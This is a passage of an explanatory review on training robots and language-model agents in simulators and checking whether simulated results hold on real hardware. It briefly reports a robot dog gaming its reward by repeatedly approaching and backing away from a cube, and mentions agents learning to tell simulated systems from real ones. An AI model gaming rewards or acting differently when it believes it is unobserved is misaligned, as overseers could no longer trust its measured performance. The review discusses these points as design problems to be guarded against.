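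The second limit is rollout length. An agent that starts from many recorded states can practise all parts of a long task in short stretches, each ending before the errors have built up. In the same slippery-floor test, the success rate was 87 per cent with rollouts of 0.2 seconds, 94 per cent with 2 seconds and 13 per cent with 20 seconds. Very short rollouts do slightly worse because a bad step may not cause a fall until after the rollout ends. A team can find a suitable length by comparing the simulator's predictions with recordings to see when they start to differ substantially.

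Even with both limits, the recordings need to be varied. A model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded many policies, including some that hadn't finished training. With the total amount of data fixed, final scores rose from 0.15 with one policy to 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. They used 20 policies for the real robot.

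On hardware, the original policy failed in all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. After training in the refitted model, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the sheet. That is a large improvement, but five successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were only 55 per cent. The team reported no hardware trials of RMA or system identification, so the ranking in the table is based only on simulation. Collecting the data also put the robot at risk, because it had to walk in conditions that its starting policy couldn't handle.

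### Adding real experience to the training

A policy can learn from real recordings alongside simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues cite several systems that do this for robots controlled from camera images. The real recordings contain true images and contacts, and the simulated ones add variety. The proportions matter. If a team has 100 real and 10,000 simulated attempts and gives each group half of the training, the policy sees each real attempt 100 times as often as each simulated one. It may then memorise the real scenes and perform poorly when somebody moves an object to a place that appears only in the simulated data. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe a method that penalises simulated steps that differ strongly from real behaviour.

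Fine-tuning continues the trial and error on the robot itself. Of these methods, only fine-tuning lets the agent experience the real consequences of its new actions, including effects that no simulator contains. But it needs a reward that real sensors can measure, and the agent makes its mistakes on real equipment. *SHOES* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning legged robots, notes that learning to walk on hardware can require a lot of data and careful supervision if the robot doesn't start with a competent policy from simulation. RTR, an earlier system described in that paper, uses a robot arm to protect a humanoid while it learns, and adjusts only a short code that modifies the policy.

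A policy can also get worse during fine-tuning, especially early on, when the critic's predictions still reflect the simulator. *SHOES* cites research on two precautions: continuing to train on earlier data and waiting before updating the policy. A team should also keep a copy of the original policy to restore if real scores fall.

### Which method to use first

The recent comparisons favour refitting what can be measured, randomizing what can't, and keeping real trials for what neither covers. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) applies the first two methods to a robot hand. The team moved each joint of the arm and hand back and forth, then fitted its stiffness and damping to the recordings. They varied the objects' mass, friction and bounciness over wider ranges, which makes sense because the arm stays the same while the objects change.

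The training range around a fitted value should match the remaining uncertainty. If tests on several glasses put the gripper's friction between 0.4 and 0.6, training over that range gives a force of 6.1 newtons and a score of 88, 2 points less than with perfect knowledge at μ = 0.5. Before narrowing a range this far, the team should check the fit on recordings not used for fitting, because an error like the one on Dai and colleagues' slippery floor would leave the true value outside the range. If the simulator still errs in the same direction after a good fit, a learned correction is a better next step than a wider range.

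Real trials are most useful for effects that are missing from both the simulator and the recordings. For example, Fey and colleagues' correction ignores motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show clearly in a few minutes of data. Someone has to run the real humanoid until its motors are hot to find out whether it still lands its jumps.

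## Two training loops followed from sensor to robot

Training on a real robot reveals what a simulator lacks but puts hardware and people at risk, so teams differ in how much of it they do. The Belfast team (Sun and colleagues) trains its agent only in the simulator and moves the real arm only after a successful preview. In *TwinBridge*, a Suzhou team (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prepares a policy in simulation and finishes training it on a real robot, with an operator ready to take over.

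### From camera to command in Belfast

The Belfast loop starts with a depth camera aimed at the table. An object detector trained on 400 pictures of the workspace finds the cube and the box, and the depth reading gives their height. The software then puts the simulated objects in the matching places. It positions each object as if it rested directly on the table, so it would misplace a box stacked on another.

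The real arm repeats the joint commands that worked in the preview, so it can't adjust if somebody moves a box afterwards. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a movement that was safe in the preview may be unsafe by the time the real arm makes it. Their system assumes that objects stay put between the preview and the real movement.

If the policy fails in the preview, training resumes. In the main experiment, the team swapped the small box for a larger one, and the simulated robot hit it under the existing policy. The software then reloaded the saved policy and the experience from its earlier training, and trained the policy for another 150,000 steps.

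The picture of the table updates in real time, and a preview can show within two seconds that the old policy no longer works. Training a new one took about two hours, though it would probably take somewhat less if no other runs shared the graphics processor. The real arm would have to wait until training finished. If somebody put down a new box every hour and each one made the policy fail, the arm would hardly ever move.

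Some changes never trigger retraining. If a cable hangs outside the camera's view, the preview succeeds and the real arm hits the cable. Other changes can appear in the simulator even though the policy has no input for them. *Digital Twin-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Obstacle Avoidance in Robot Manipulators* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system that could adapt only to changes in the agent's observations, such as the size of the box. The new version has the same limit.

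### Learning from demonstrations that stop short

The 2024 version relearned by trial and error alone. In the new version, an operator also guides the simulated arm past the box with a virtual-reality controller. A common way to use such demonstrations is to add an imitation term to the policy's objective that penalises departures from what the operator did. This works badly with poor demonstrations. If every demonstration stops 5 cm short of the cube, the policy is penalised for going further.

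The Belfast team trains a separate network to copy the operator and lets it influence only the critic, the network that predicts future reward. For the next situation, the software calculates one value for continuing with the agent's own policy and another for continuing with the copy. It then combines them:

value = 0.8 × (the higher of the two) + 0.2 × (the lower of the two)

Suppose the agent's own policy is worth 100 points and the copy 200. The combined value is 180, so the agent learns to seek situations from which the operator's route works well. Once its own policy is worth 250, the combined value is 240, and the agent has no incentive to return to copying.

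When the human demonstrations never reached the cube, policies trained this way succeeded in 83 to 100 per cent of simulated test attempts, depending on which of two versions of the formula the team used. Two other methods, which included an imitation term, succeeded in 0 to 17 per cent. Those methods also mixed the demonstrations into the critic's training data, so the imitation term may not be the only reason they did worse.

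Each percentage is an average over six training runs, with 100 test attempts per run. The reported averages and spreads are possible only if every run's policy either always succeeded or always failed. So 83 per cent means that five of the six policies always succeeded, and 17 per cent means that only one did.

Training without demonstrations also reached 100 per cent in this scene. Complete demonstrations reduced the number of training attempts with a collision from 422 to about 130 out of 3,000, but simulated collisions do no damage. The case for demonstrations therefore depends on three harder scenes, which the team tested only in simulation, with a scripted route in place of the operator.

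| Scene | Source of demonstrations | Successful runs of six: trial and error alone | With an imitation term | Belfast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Operator, stopping short of the cube | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Pillar across the usual path | Script | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Tall box in the pillar's place | Script | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Cube moved by 19 cm | Script | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Demonstrations were decisive with the pillar, but the rival method did much better with the tall box, and the Belfast method did no better than trial and error with the moved cube. A team with a new scene can't tell in advance which method will work, so it may be best to run several side by side and keep whichever policy passes the preview.

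One person, who had used virtual reality occasionally, made all the human demonstrations. An attempt counted only if the arm avoided the wall and the box. For the complete set, the arm also had to reach the cube within five seconds, and the operator needed 230 attempts and 35 minutes to get 10 that qualified. For the set that stopped short of the cube, getting 10 took 77 attempts and 10 minutes. Policies from the easier set were almost as good, so it seems the better use of an operator's time, though other operators might do better or worse.

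For the real arm, the evidence is a video in which it clears the larger box after retraining.

### Other ways to detect a change and resume training

A failed preview is a good trigger when the simulator contains the change. Otherwise, the signal has to come from the real system. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used prediction errors as this signal in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their world model continuously predicted the next 15 observations and rewards of a model car. If the average error for observations or rewards rose more than three standard deviations above its usual level, both the world model and the policy resumed training on data from the car itself.

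The team first tried this when moving the car from its simulator to a real track. The car drove jerkily and crashed, the software detected the change, and driving became stable after about eight minutes of further learning. The car took roughly half an hour to recover the reward it had earned in simulation. The team then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20 per cent and the error in the car's rate of turning rose sharply, but the average observation error hardly changed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a summary figure can hide changes in individual quantities, and that detectors based on errors may react late to gradual changes. It is safer to monitor each important quantity separately.

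Domberg and Schildbach point out that an agent learning on the real robot has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. That is tolerable for a model car. They suggest that a damaged inspection robot in a factory should relearn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a rover on another planet may have to keep trying.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the relearning back into simulation, starting from failures of a real robot arm. A vision-language model identifies from the video what went wrong, and the software rebuilds that scene in a simulator and varies it. The policy trains on corrected attempts there before it returns to the arm. Scanning the workspace takes 25 to 30 minutes but is needed only once. New objects take another 5 to 10 minutes, and collecting the simulated attempts takes 10. Over four tasks, success under the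 conditions that had caused failures rose from 26 to 90 per cent. It reached only 77.5 per cent when the same amount of practice was spread over broadly randomized scenes.

Teams also have to decide what to do with old experience. Domberg and Schildbach discard everything from before the change, because a car still training on data from tyres with good grip might keep cornering too fast. But the car may then lose old skills. Yu and colleagues keep the original demonstrations in the training data. When they left the demonstrations out, success under the original conditions fell from 94 to 85 per cent, while success under the failure conditions fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that some changes recur, in which case a team can save a policy for each condition.

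Relearning can keep up with a system that changes slowly. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, simulated the 14 gates between a Danish fjord and the North Sea, with a control action every ten minutes. When a new weather forecast arrives every six hours, the software updates its digital twin and learns a new strategy for the next three days, while the old strategy stays in use. The Belfast arm can't keep using its old policy while it relearns, because it would hit the box.

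### What simulation supplied in TwinBridge

TwinBridge covers five laboratory tasks: lifting a centrifuge tube from a rack, removing the lid of a Petri dish, loading a tube into a centrifuge, attaching a pipette tip, and pipetting. Sun, Qiu and colleagues laid scanned scenes over a physics engine and trained a starting policy in that simulation, first on simulated demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

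The simulator also provided a reward for use on the real robot. If the only reward comes at the end, a policy that carries the tube to the centrifuge and just misses the hole scores no better than one that never touches the tube. A simulator can give credit for partial progress because it tracks whether the fingers have a firm grip and how deep the tube sits.

The team divided each task into events that must happen in order, such as gripping the tube and clearing the rack. The agent gets credit for each event only once. Between events, it gets credit only for beating its best progress in that attempt, so pulling the tube out and pushing it back in earns nothing. This prevents the agent from collecting points as Amigo and colleagues' robot dog did, by repeatedly approaching a cube and backing away.

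The agent also has to give the credit back at the end. At each step, the extra reward is

β(γΦ′ − Φ)

where Φ grows with the credit so far, Φ′ is its value after the step, γ is the discount factor and β sets the scale. Φ is zero at the start, and the software resets it to zero when the attempt ends. In the discounted total over an attempt of T steps, everything in between cancels out:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ = 0

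An agent that grips the tube and then only holds it therefore gains nothing overall from the credit. The credit makes useful steps easier to discover, but which policy is best still depends on the final outcome, the time taken and penalties for invalid actions.

A real camera can't measure grip or depth directly, so the team trained a network to recognise the events and estimate progress from images. Most of its examples were simulated images, which the simulator labelled automatically, and people labelled a small number of real recordings. On 50 real recordings held back from training, the network scored 99.3 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed events and false alarms. But all 50 were of successful attempts, so the test doesn't measure how often the network would give credit for a failed grasp, the kind of error that misled policies in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

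### Twenty-five minutes on the real robot

On the real robot, the reward network stayed fixed while the policy and its critic continued to learn. The operator could override the policy at any moment, and the agent learned from the operator's corrections as well as its own actions. Each task took at most 25 minutes of real interaction. In the last ten episodes of each task, the robot succeeded without help in 98 per cent of attempts on average, or 49 out of 50.

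| Method | Starting policy from simulation | Reward on the real robot | Mean success in the last ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinBridge | Yes | For progress and outcome | 98% |
| TwinBridge without the starting policy | No | For progress and outcome | 92% |
| HIL-ConRFT | No | For outcome only | 44% |

The starting policy added only three successes in 50 attempts, too few to be sure that the final policies differ. It more clearly helped the robot learn faster, reaching 80 per cent success at lifting the tube after about 4 minutes instead of 9, and at removing the lid after about 8 instead of 13. The reward for progress seems to have mattered more, since it accounts for the difference between 44 and 92 per cent.

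The TwinBridge result mainly shows a saving in robot time, because the competing methods might have caught up given more training. *ConRFT* (2025), which introduced HIL-ConRFT, reports 96.3 per cent success on its own tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of real-world training. HIL-SERL, another method that uses human corrections, reached only 4 per cent in the TwinBridge comparison, but *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reached 100 per cent on nearly all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours.

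The twin in *TwinRL*, the system that starts from a smartphone scan, moves objects along prescribed paths instead of fully computing the contact forces, so the robot still has to learn how a tight fit feels after simulation. Before real practice, policies for inserting a hexagonal block succeeded in at most 70 per cent of attempts, even with simulated demonstrations added to the real ones. After about 14 minutes of practice on the robot, the success rate reached 100 per cent.

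The same experiments showed that more simulated experience can be harmful. When the team prepared the agent with 20 successful simulated attempts, it needed 3,500 real steps to reach 100 per cent success. With 40 failed attempts added, it took 7,000 steps and reached only 70 per cent, probably because the simulated failures were unlike those on a real robot. In *TwinRL*'s separate evaluation after training, success averaged 95 per cent, slightly below the near-100 per cent of the training curves, so TwinBridge's 98 per cent might also fall a little in a separate test.

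### Where the two loops differ

| | Belfast arm | TwinBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera data goes to | The simulator | The policy and the reward network |
| The simulated scene | Follows the cube and the box | Built before real training |
| The policy learns | In simulation only | In simulation, then on the real robot |
| The operator | Demonstrates in simulation after a failed preview | Takes over the real robot when necessary |
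| Time to learn | About two hours of computing | Up to 25 minutes on the robot, after preparation in simulation |
| Evidence from hardware | A video | The last ten episodes of each task |

The Belfast simulator is live, but its agent never learns from the real arm. Only a failed preview triggers retraining, so the agent isn't retrained if the preview succeeds and the real arm then fails. TwinBridge's simulator is a snapshot, but its agent learns from every real attempt, including effects the physics engine gets wrong. Neither system requires a person to approve each movement in advance. The Belfast software releases the commands itself after a successful preview, and the TwinBridge operator steps in only while the robot is moving.

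The choice should depend mostly on whether the task involves contact. Moving an arm around a box requires accurate positions, which a camera can supply, and a collision could hurt someone, so it makes sense to train in the simulator. Pushing a tube into a tight hole depends on forces that the simulator may get wrong, and a failed attempt usually wastes little more than a tube, so it makes sense to train on the real robot. If the tube would normally contain something dangerous, the team could fill it with water for training.

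## Testing whether simulated results hold in reality

The hardware evidence for the Belfast arm is a video, and TwinBridge's 98 per cent comes from 50 attempts. Neither shows how closely the simulator predicted the robot's behaviour. To find that out, a team has to run the same policies in the simulator and on the real system and compare the outcomes.

### Running the same policies in both worlds

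The team should decide how to score the agent before seeing any results, and score it the same way in simulation and in reality. Small mismatches are easy to introduce. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) gave a real arm a quarter of a point when an object slipped from its grasp, but their scoring in simulation had no equivalent. A small part of any gap they measured between simulated and real results could therefore come from the scoring rather than the physics.

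Each real attempt then needs to be paired with a simulated attempt that starts the same way. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the software chose starting positions in the simulator and overlaid the simulated image on the live camera image, and an operator moved the real objects until the two matched. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the real and simulated attempts. For each real starting position, they averaged the results of 20 simulated attempts that started within a 2 cm square, because a tiny difference in placement can decide whether a grasp holds.

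The gap needs an interval around it. Take the policy that succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 70 of 100 real ones. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the 25-point gap is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.051

and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 35 points. Running 10,000 simulated attempts instead of 100 would only reduce the margin from 10 points to 9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the real trials. Running 400 real trials would reduce it to 6.

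The team has to repeat the test whenever it changes the simulator. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a change to the world model's training raised the average correlation between simulated and real success from 0.60 to 0.89, so the earlier figure no longer described the simulator. The team also needs new real trials if it has refitted the simulator to the old ones, or if it picked the policy for its high simulated score, since that score is probably inflated.

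The benchmark *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, whose simulation-trained agent failed almost completely outside the simulator, used an intermediate set-up to locate the cause. The agent learned the video game Breakout in simulation, then played 100 test games in each of three set-ups. One was the original simulation. In another, the agent watched the screen through a camera, but the game still waited for each of its moves. In the last, the game ran at normal speed on a second computer, and the agent pressed the keys electronically. The score was

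(agent − random play) / (average human − random play)

so 0 means no better than random play and 1 means as good as an average person. The agent scored 11.6 in the simulation, 0.006 with the camera and 0.02 in the full physical set-up. These are averages over the middle half of the games.

Slow reactions can't explain the collapse, because it also happened when the game waited for the agent. The camera image was slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which wouldn't stop a person from playing. Agents trained in the two physical set-ups scored 0.65 and 0.49, so the task was possible with a camera, though their training took 8 and 19 days instead of about 7 hours. The 95 per cent interval for the simulated score was 11.3 to 12.0, so the size of the gap is hardly in doubt. But the experiment covered one game and one trained agent per set-up, so the interval doesn't include variation between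 training runs.

### Ranking policies, predicting scores and predicting failures

At minimum, a useful simulator ranks policies correctly, so a team knows which one to try on the robot first. Predicting their scores is harder, and a team needs those predictions to decide whether a policy is good enough to use at all. Predicting particular failures is hardest, for example that an arm will sometimes drop the glass but never hit the wall. Safety decisions depend on this, because two policies that both fail in 10 per cent of attempts can do very different amounts of harm. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on using world models as test environments, has similar aims, though it mainly measures whether simulated and real rankings agree.

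Five invented policies show how far apart the first two claims can be:

| Policy | Success in reality | Success in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 62% |
| B | 35% | 71% |
| C | 50% | 80% |
| D | 60% | 86% |
| E | 75% | 95% |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation r. With R for a policy's real score, S for its simulated score, and a bar for the average over all policies,

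r = Σ(S − S̄)(R − R̄) / √(Σ(S − S̄)² × Σ(R − R̄)²)

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the simulated scores, plotted against the real ones, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is around 0 when the scores are unrelated. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. Both equal 1 here, because each simulated score is exactly 50 points plus 0.6 times the real score.

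A further measure, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, shows how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and finds the largest difference in real scores. It then averages these differences over the n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × (1 if i and j are in the wrong order, otherwise 0)

The table's MMRV is 0. If the simulated scores of B and C were swapped, each of those two policies would contribute 0.15, the difference between their real-world scores, and the MMRV would be 0.30/5 = 0.06.

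This simulator is perfect by all three measures, yet it overstates every policy's success rate by 20 to 42 points. A team that required 85 per cent success would approve policy D, which fails in four of ten real attempts. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of policies for a surgical robot, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success, which is 30.8 points for the table. The mean bias can be small even when individual errors are large, because overstatements and understatements cancel. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared a world model with another simulator, not with real robots, over 24 combinations of task, setting and policy. The mean bias was only 0.42 points, but the average size of the errors was 7.08 points.

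A high correlation can be partly luck when a team tests only a few policies. A simulator that ranked policies at random would put three of them in the right order one time in six. With five policies, the correlation would exceed 0.88 about one time in 40 even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated. Including one very bad policy and one excellent one will also produce a high correlation, even if the simulator can't separate the policies in between, which are usually the ones a team has to choose from.

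### How well physics-based simulators predict real robots

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm. Five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which follow written instructions using camera images, attempted nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 attempts on the real arm. The team varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects to be handled. Averaged over these changes, the rank correlation ρ between simulated and real results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER, an older simulator that pastes backgrounds from real photographs into its images.

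The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance changed. The following table shows the paper's measurements of how harmful each change was. Each policy's least harmful change is scored 0 and its most harmful 1, and the scores are averaged over the policies.

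| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

A team relying on VLA-Arena would have focused on changes in layout, although unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble on the real robot. But each policy made only about 45 real attempts per kind of change, so the real success rates have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way, and some of the apparent ranking mistakes could be due to chance.

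Simulators built from scans of the actual scene seem to predict real performance better. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned short videos of six real scenes into Gaussian splats and combined them with a physics engine. The correlation between policies' simulated and real performance averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. They also tested the policies in LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulator. Nearly all of them succeeded there in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts, too similar a result to rank them, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

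To reach these figures in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues first trained the policies briefly on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes, to adapt them to simulated images. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably, but too much training also lowered it. *A Practical Recipe* found the same pattern, with the best agreement at ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the simulated weaknesses matched the real ones less well than with no extra training. The extra training changes the policy, so a team that wants to know the gap between its simulated and real results should also run the adjusted version on the robot.

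### How well video world models predict real robots

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each action. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and the whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. People judged the generated eight-second videos. The policies' ranking in simulation was accurate, but their success rates were lower than in the real trials.

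Simulators can make tasks easier or harder than they are in reality. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier, though the test covered only three policies, with five real attempts per policy on each task. In *DREAM* (2026), success in a simulated reconstruction was 7 to 14 points below real success, except in one case where the two were equal. Teams therefore can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a standard amount. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are still useful for ranking.

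*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, r = 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, the world model received the first image and the recorded actions from each session, so the policies never had to react to its generated images. This makes the test easier, because the actions can reveal what happened in reality. If a real gripper missed and reached again, for example, the second reach shows that the first one failed. When a policy trains inside a world model, its actions don't contain this information. When Jain and colleagues let policies act on the images of an openly available video model, Ctrl-World, the model generated so much false content during contact with objects that the MMRV was 0.22.

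There is some evidence that world models can predict particular kinds of failure. Yin and colleagues compared the failures their world model predicted with those on a real robot, using 50 simulated and 20 real attempts per policy, and found that the proportions of each kind broadly matched. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into camera images and looked for unsafe behaviour in the predicted videos. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. This is a good way to find dangers, because a confirmed failure is worth knowing about even if other predictions are wrong. A predicted video without an accident is much weaker evidence about safety, since the same world model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere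 and had difficulty with contact and small objects.

### What a few real trials can show

If a robot succeeds in 49 of 50 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 89 to 99.9 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the robot would do this well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the upper limit, a result this bad or worse would be equally unlikely. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies report only 20 to 40 trials. With 14 successes in 20, the interval runs from 46 to 88 per cent.

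A system that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so a higher failure rate is unlikely, but 1 per cent is still plausible. A robot arm with that failure rate that makes 1,000 movements a day would fail about ten times a day. As a rule of thumb, n attempts without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 500 hours at one a minute. Even then, the limit applies only to the conditions tested, so 30,000 attempts with the same dry glass would provide little evidence about how often the arm fails with wet ones.

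Simulation can make the real trials go further. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, runs a small number of tests in both worlds and many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average of the extra simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If tests run in both settings average 0.70 in reality and 0.85 in simulation, the simulator scores 0.15 too high on average. If the extra simulated tests average 0.82, the corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67. With 60 objects tested in both settings and 700 more in simulation only, a refined version of this calculation narrowed the 90 per cent interval from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that width with real tests alone would have taken over a quarter more hardware testing than the team did. Badithela and colleagues report that the method reduces the number of trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent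 or slightly more.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72 in that experiment. In another, it was close to zero and simulation saved nothing. Extra simulated tests eventually stop helping because the correction still depends on the 60 pairs. The method's guarantee also assumes that the extra tests cover the same range of objects as the real ones, which Badithela and colleagues could only approximate with a library of 3D models.

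### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers check a simulator through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The one-kilogram box from the discussion of physics engines illustrates all three. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a push of 4.5 newtons should slide it 29 cm in the first second.

Verification checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly. If the engine gives 35 cm when the correct solution is 29 cm, there is a programming error or the time step is too long, and halving the step will show whether the step is the cause. Validation checks whether the equations and their values describe the real system well enough for the intended use. An engine that gives 29 cm passes verification but fails validation if the real friction coefficient is 0.5, because the real box doesn't move. Uncertainty quantification measures how uncertainty in the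 inputs affects the result. If measurements only put the coefficient between 0.4 and 0.5, the box may slide anywhere from 0 to 29 cm, so nobody should approve a plan that needs it to slide 10 cm.

A learned world model has no equations of motion to check by hand, so nearly all the evidence that its results hold in reality has to come from validation, which means running paired tests in the simulator and the real world. Verification can still find faults in the software around the model.

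### What official bodies ask for

NASA first issued its Standard for Models and Simulations in 2008, in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the program's test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they knew the program overstated damage from small pieces, although nobody had tested whether it also did so for pieces this large.

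The standard, which NASA last revised in 2024, grades the evidence behind a simulation on several factors, including verification, validation, input data quality and the treatment of uncertainty. Analysts who use a simulation outside its tested limits must also warn decision-makers. NASA lets each programme decide how much credibility a decision requires.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers of fully automated vehicles use simulated tests as part of the evidence for approval. The manufacturer must first show that its virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and software behind those tests, is credible. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions in question. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that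 assist a driver with steering and speed, includes a similar assessment. Neither regulation sets a minimum correlation or a maximum gap between simulated and real results, so manufacturers have to choose and justify their own measures.

A simulator that keeps changing is harder to assess than one with fixed releases. The National Academies' 2024 report on digital twins therefore recommends making verification, validation and uncertainty quantification part of a twin from the start and throughout its life. This advice is for research agencies and doesn't bind manufacturers. If a twin refits its friction values every night, a team could automatically rerun a fixed set of recorded movements after each refit, and repeat the physical trials whenever the errors grow or a value leaves the range covered by earlier trials.

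## Simulated software tools and users for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that look something up, send a message, buy something or change a record. Each call consists of the tool's name and some values, such as an order number and an amount, and the tool returns text. In customer service, a mistaken call can cancel the wrong flight or send one customer's address to another. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many such mistakes, so developers usually let it practise on simulated tools, and often on simulated customers too.

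Even harmless tools are awkward to train on. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a web search service typically takes two to three seconds per query and may allow only 100 queries a minute. At that limit, a million queries would take almost a week, and training can need several million. Many services also charge for each call. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that real systems hold private data and that nobody can reproduce their state exactly. For example, once an agent has cancelled a booking, its next attempt starts from a different state.

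### A working copy of the software

The most dependable imitation is a program that follows the same rules as the real software but has its own records. τ-bench, a widely used test for customer-service agents, simulates a small airline and a small shop this way. Each has a database, tools that read and change it, and a written policy on matters such as cancellations. At the end of a conversation, the software compares the database with the expected result and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It then restores the original records for the next attempt.

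*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes two other commonly used simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text-based household game in which the agent types commands to walk through rooms and clean, heat or move objects. WebShop imitates a shopping site with a large collection of real products.

A working copy of a tool is easy to keep current, because its records have the same form as the real ones and software can copy them across every night. But programmers have to build and maintain a copy of every tool, so a company whose agent uses 50 services would need 50 copies.

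### A language model that invents the replies

The alternative is to have a language model write what the tool might have returned. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Simia. The simulating model receives the tools' specifications, the format of their replies, an example of a completed task and the conversation so far. In one case, an agent looked up a customer whose profile the simulator didn't have, so the simulator made up an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. If such details are too obviously invented, an agent may learn to distinguish simulated systems from real ones, and it can get this wrong.

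Simia trains agents in two ways. In the first, the OpenAI models GPT-5 and o4-mini write whole practice conversations, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. About 5,000 existing airline and shop conversations served as examples for 90,000 new ones, and the agent learns to imitate the new ones. In the second, the agent makes its own tool calls, and o4-mini writes each reply and decides at the end whether the task succeeded. The following success rates, in per cent, are for two small open models.

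| Training | Airline and shop tasks (Qwen3-8B) | Office tasks (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 23.8 | 19.2 |
| Imitation of the original examples | 35.7 | 25.9 |
| Imitation of simulated conversations | 49.3 | 42.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with simulated tools | 51.0 | 49.6 |

A larger model with 32 billion parameters reached 58.9 per cent on the airline and shop tasks after imitation alone, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.2 per cent. Most of these large improvements came from imitating conversations written by stronger models, so the agents may have picked up those models' skill as well as experience with tools. Practice with simulated tools added only 1.7 points on the airline and shop tasks and 7 on the office tasks. The test for the airline and shop tasks, τ²-Bench, is itself a simulation in which a language model plays the customer, so the result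 shows transfer from one simulator to another. On WebShop, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse after imitating the simulated conversations than after imitating only the original examples.

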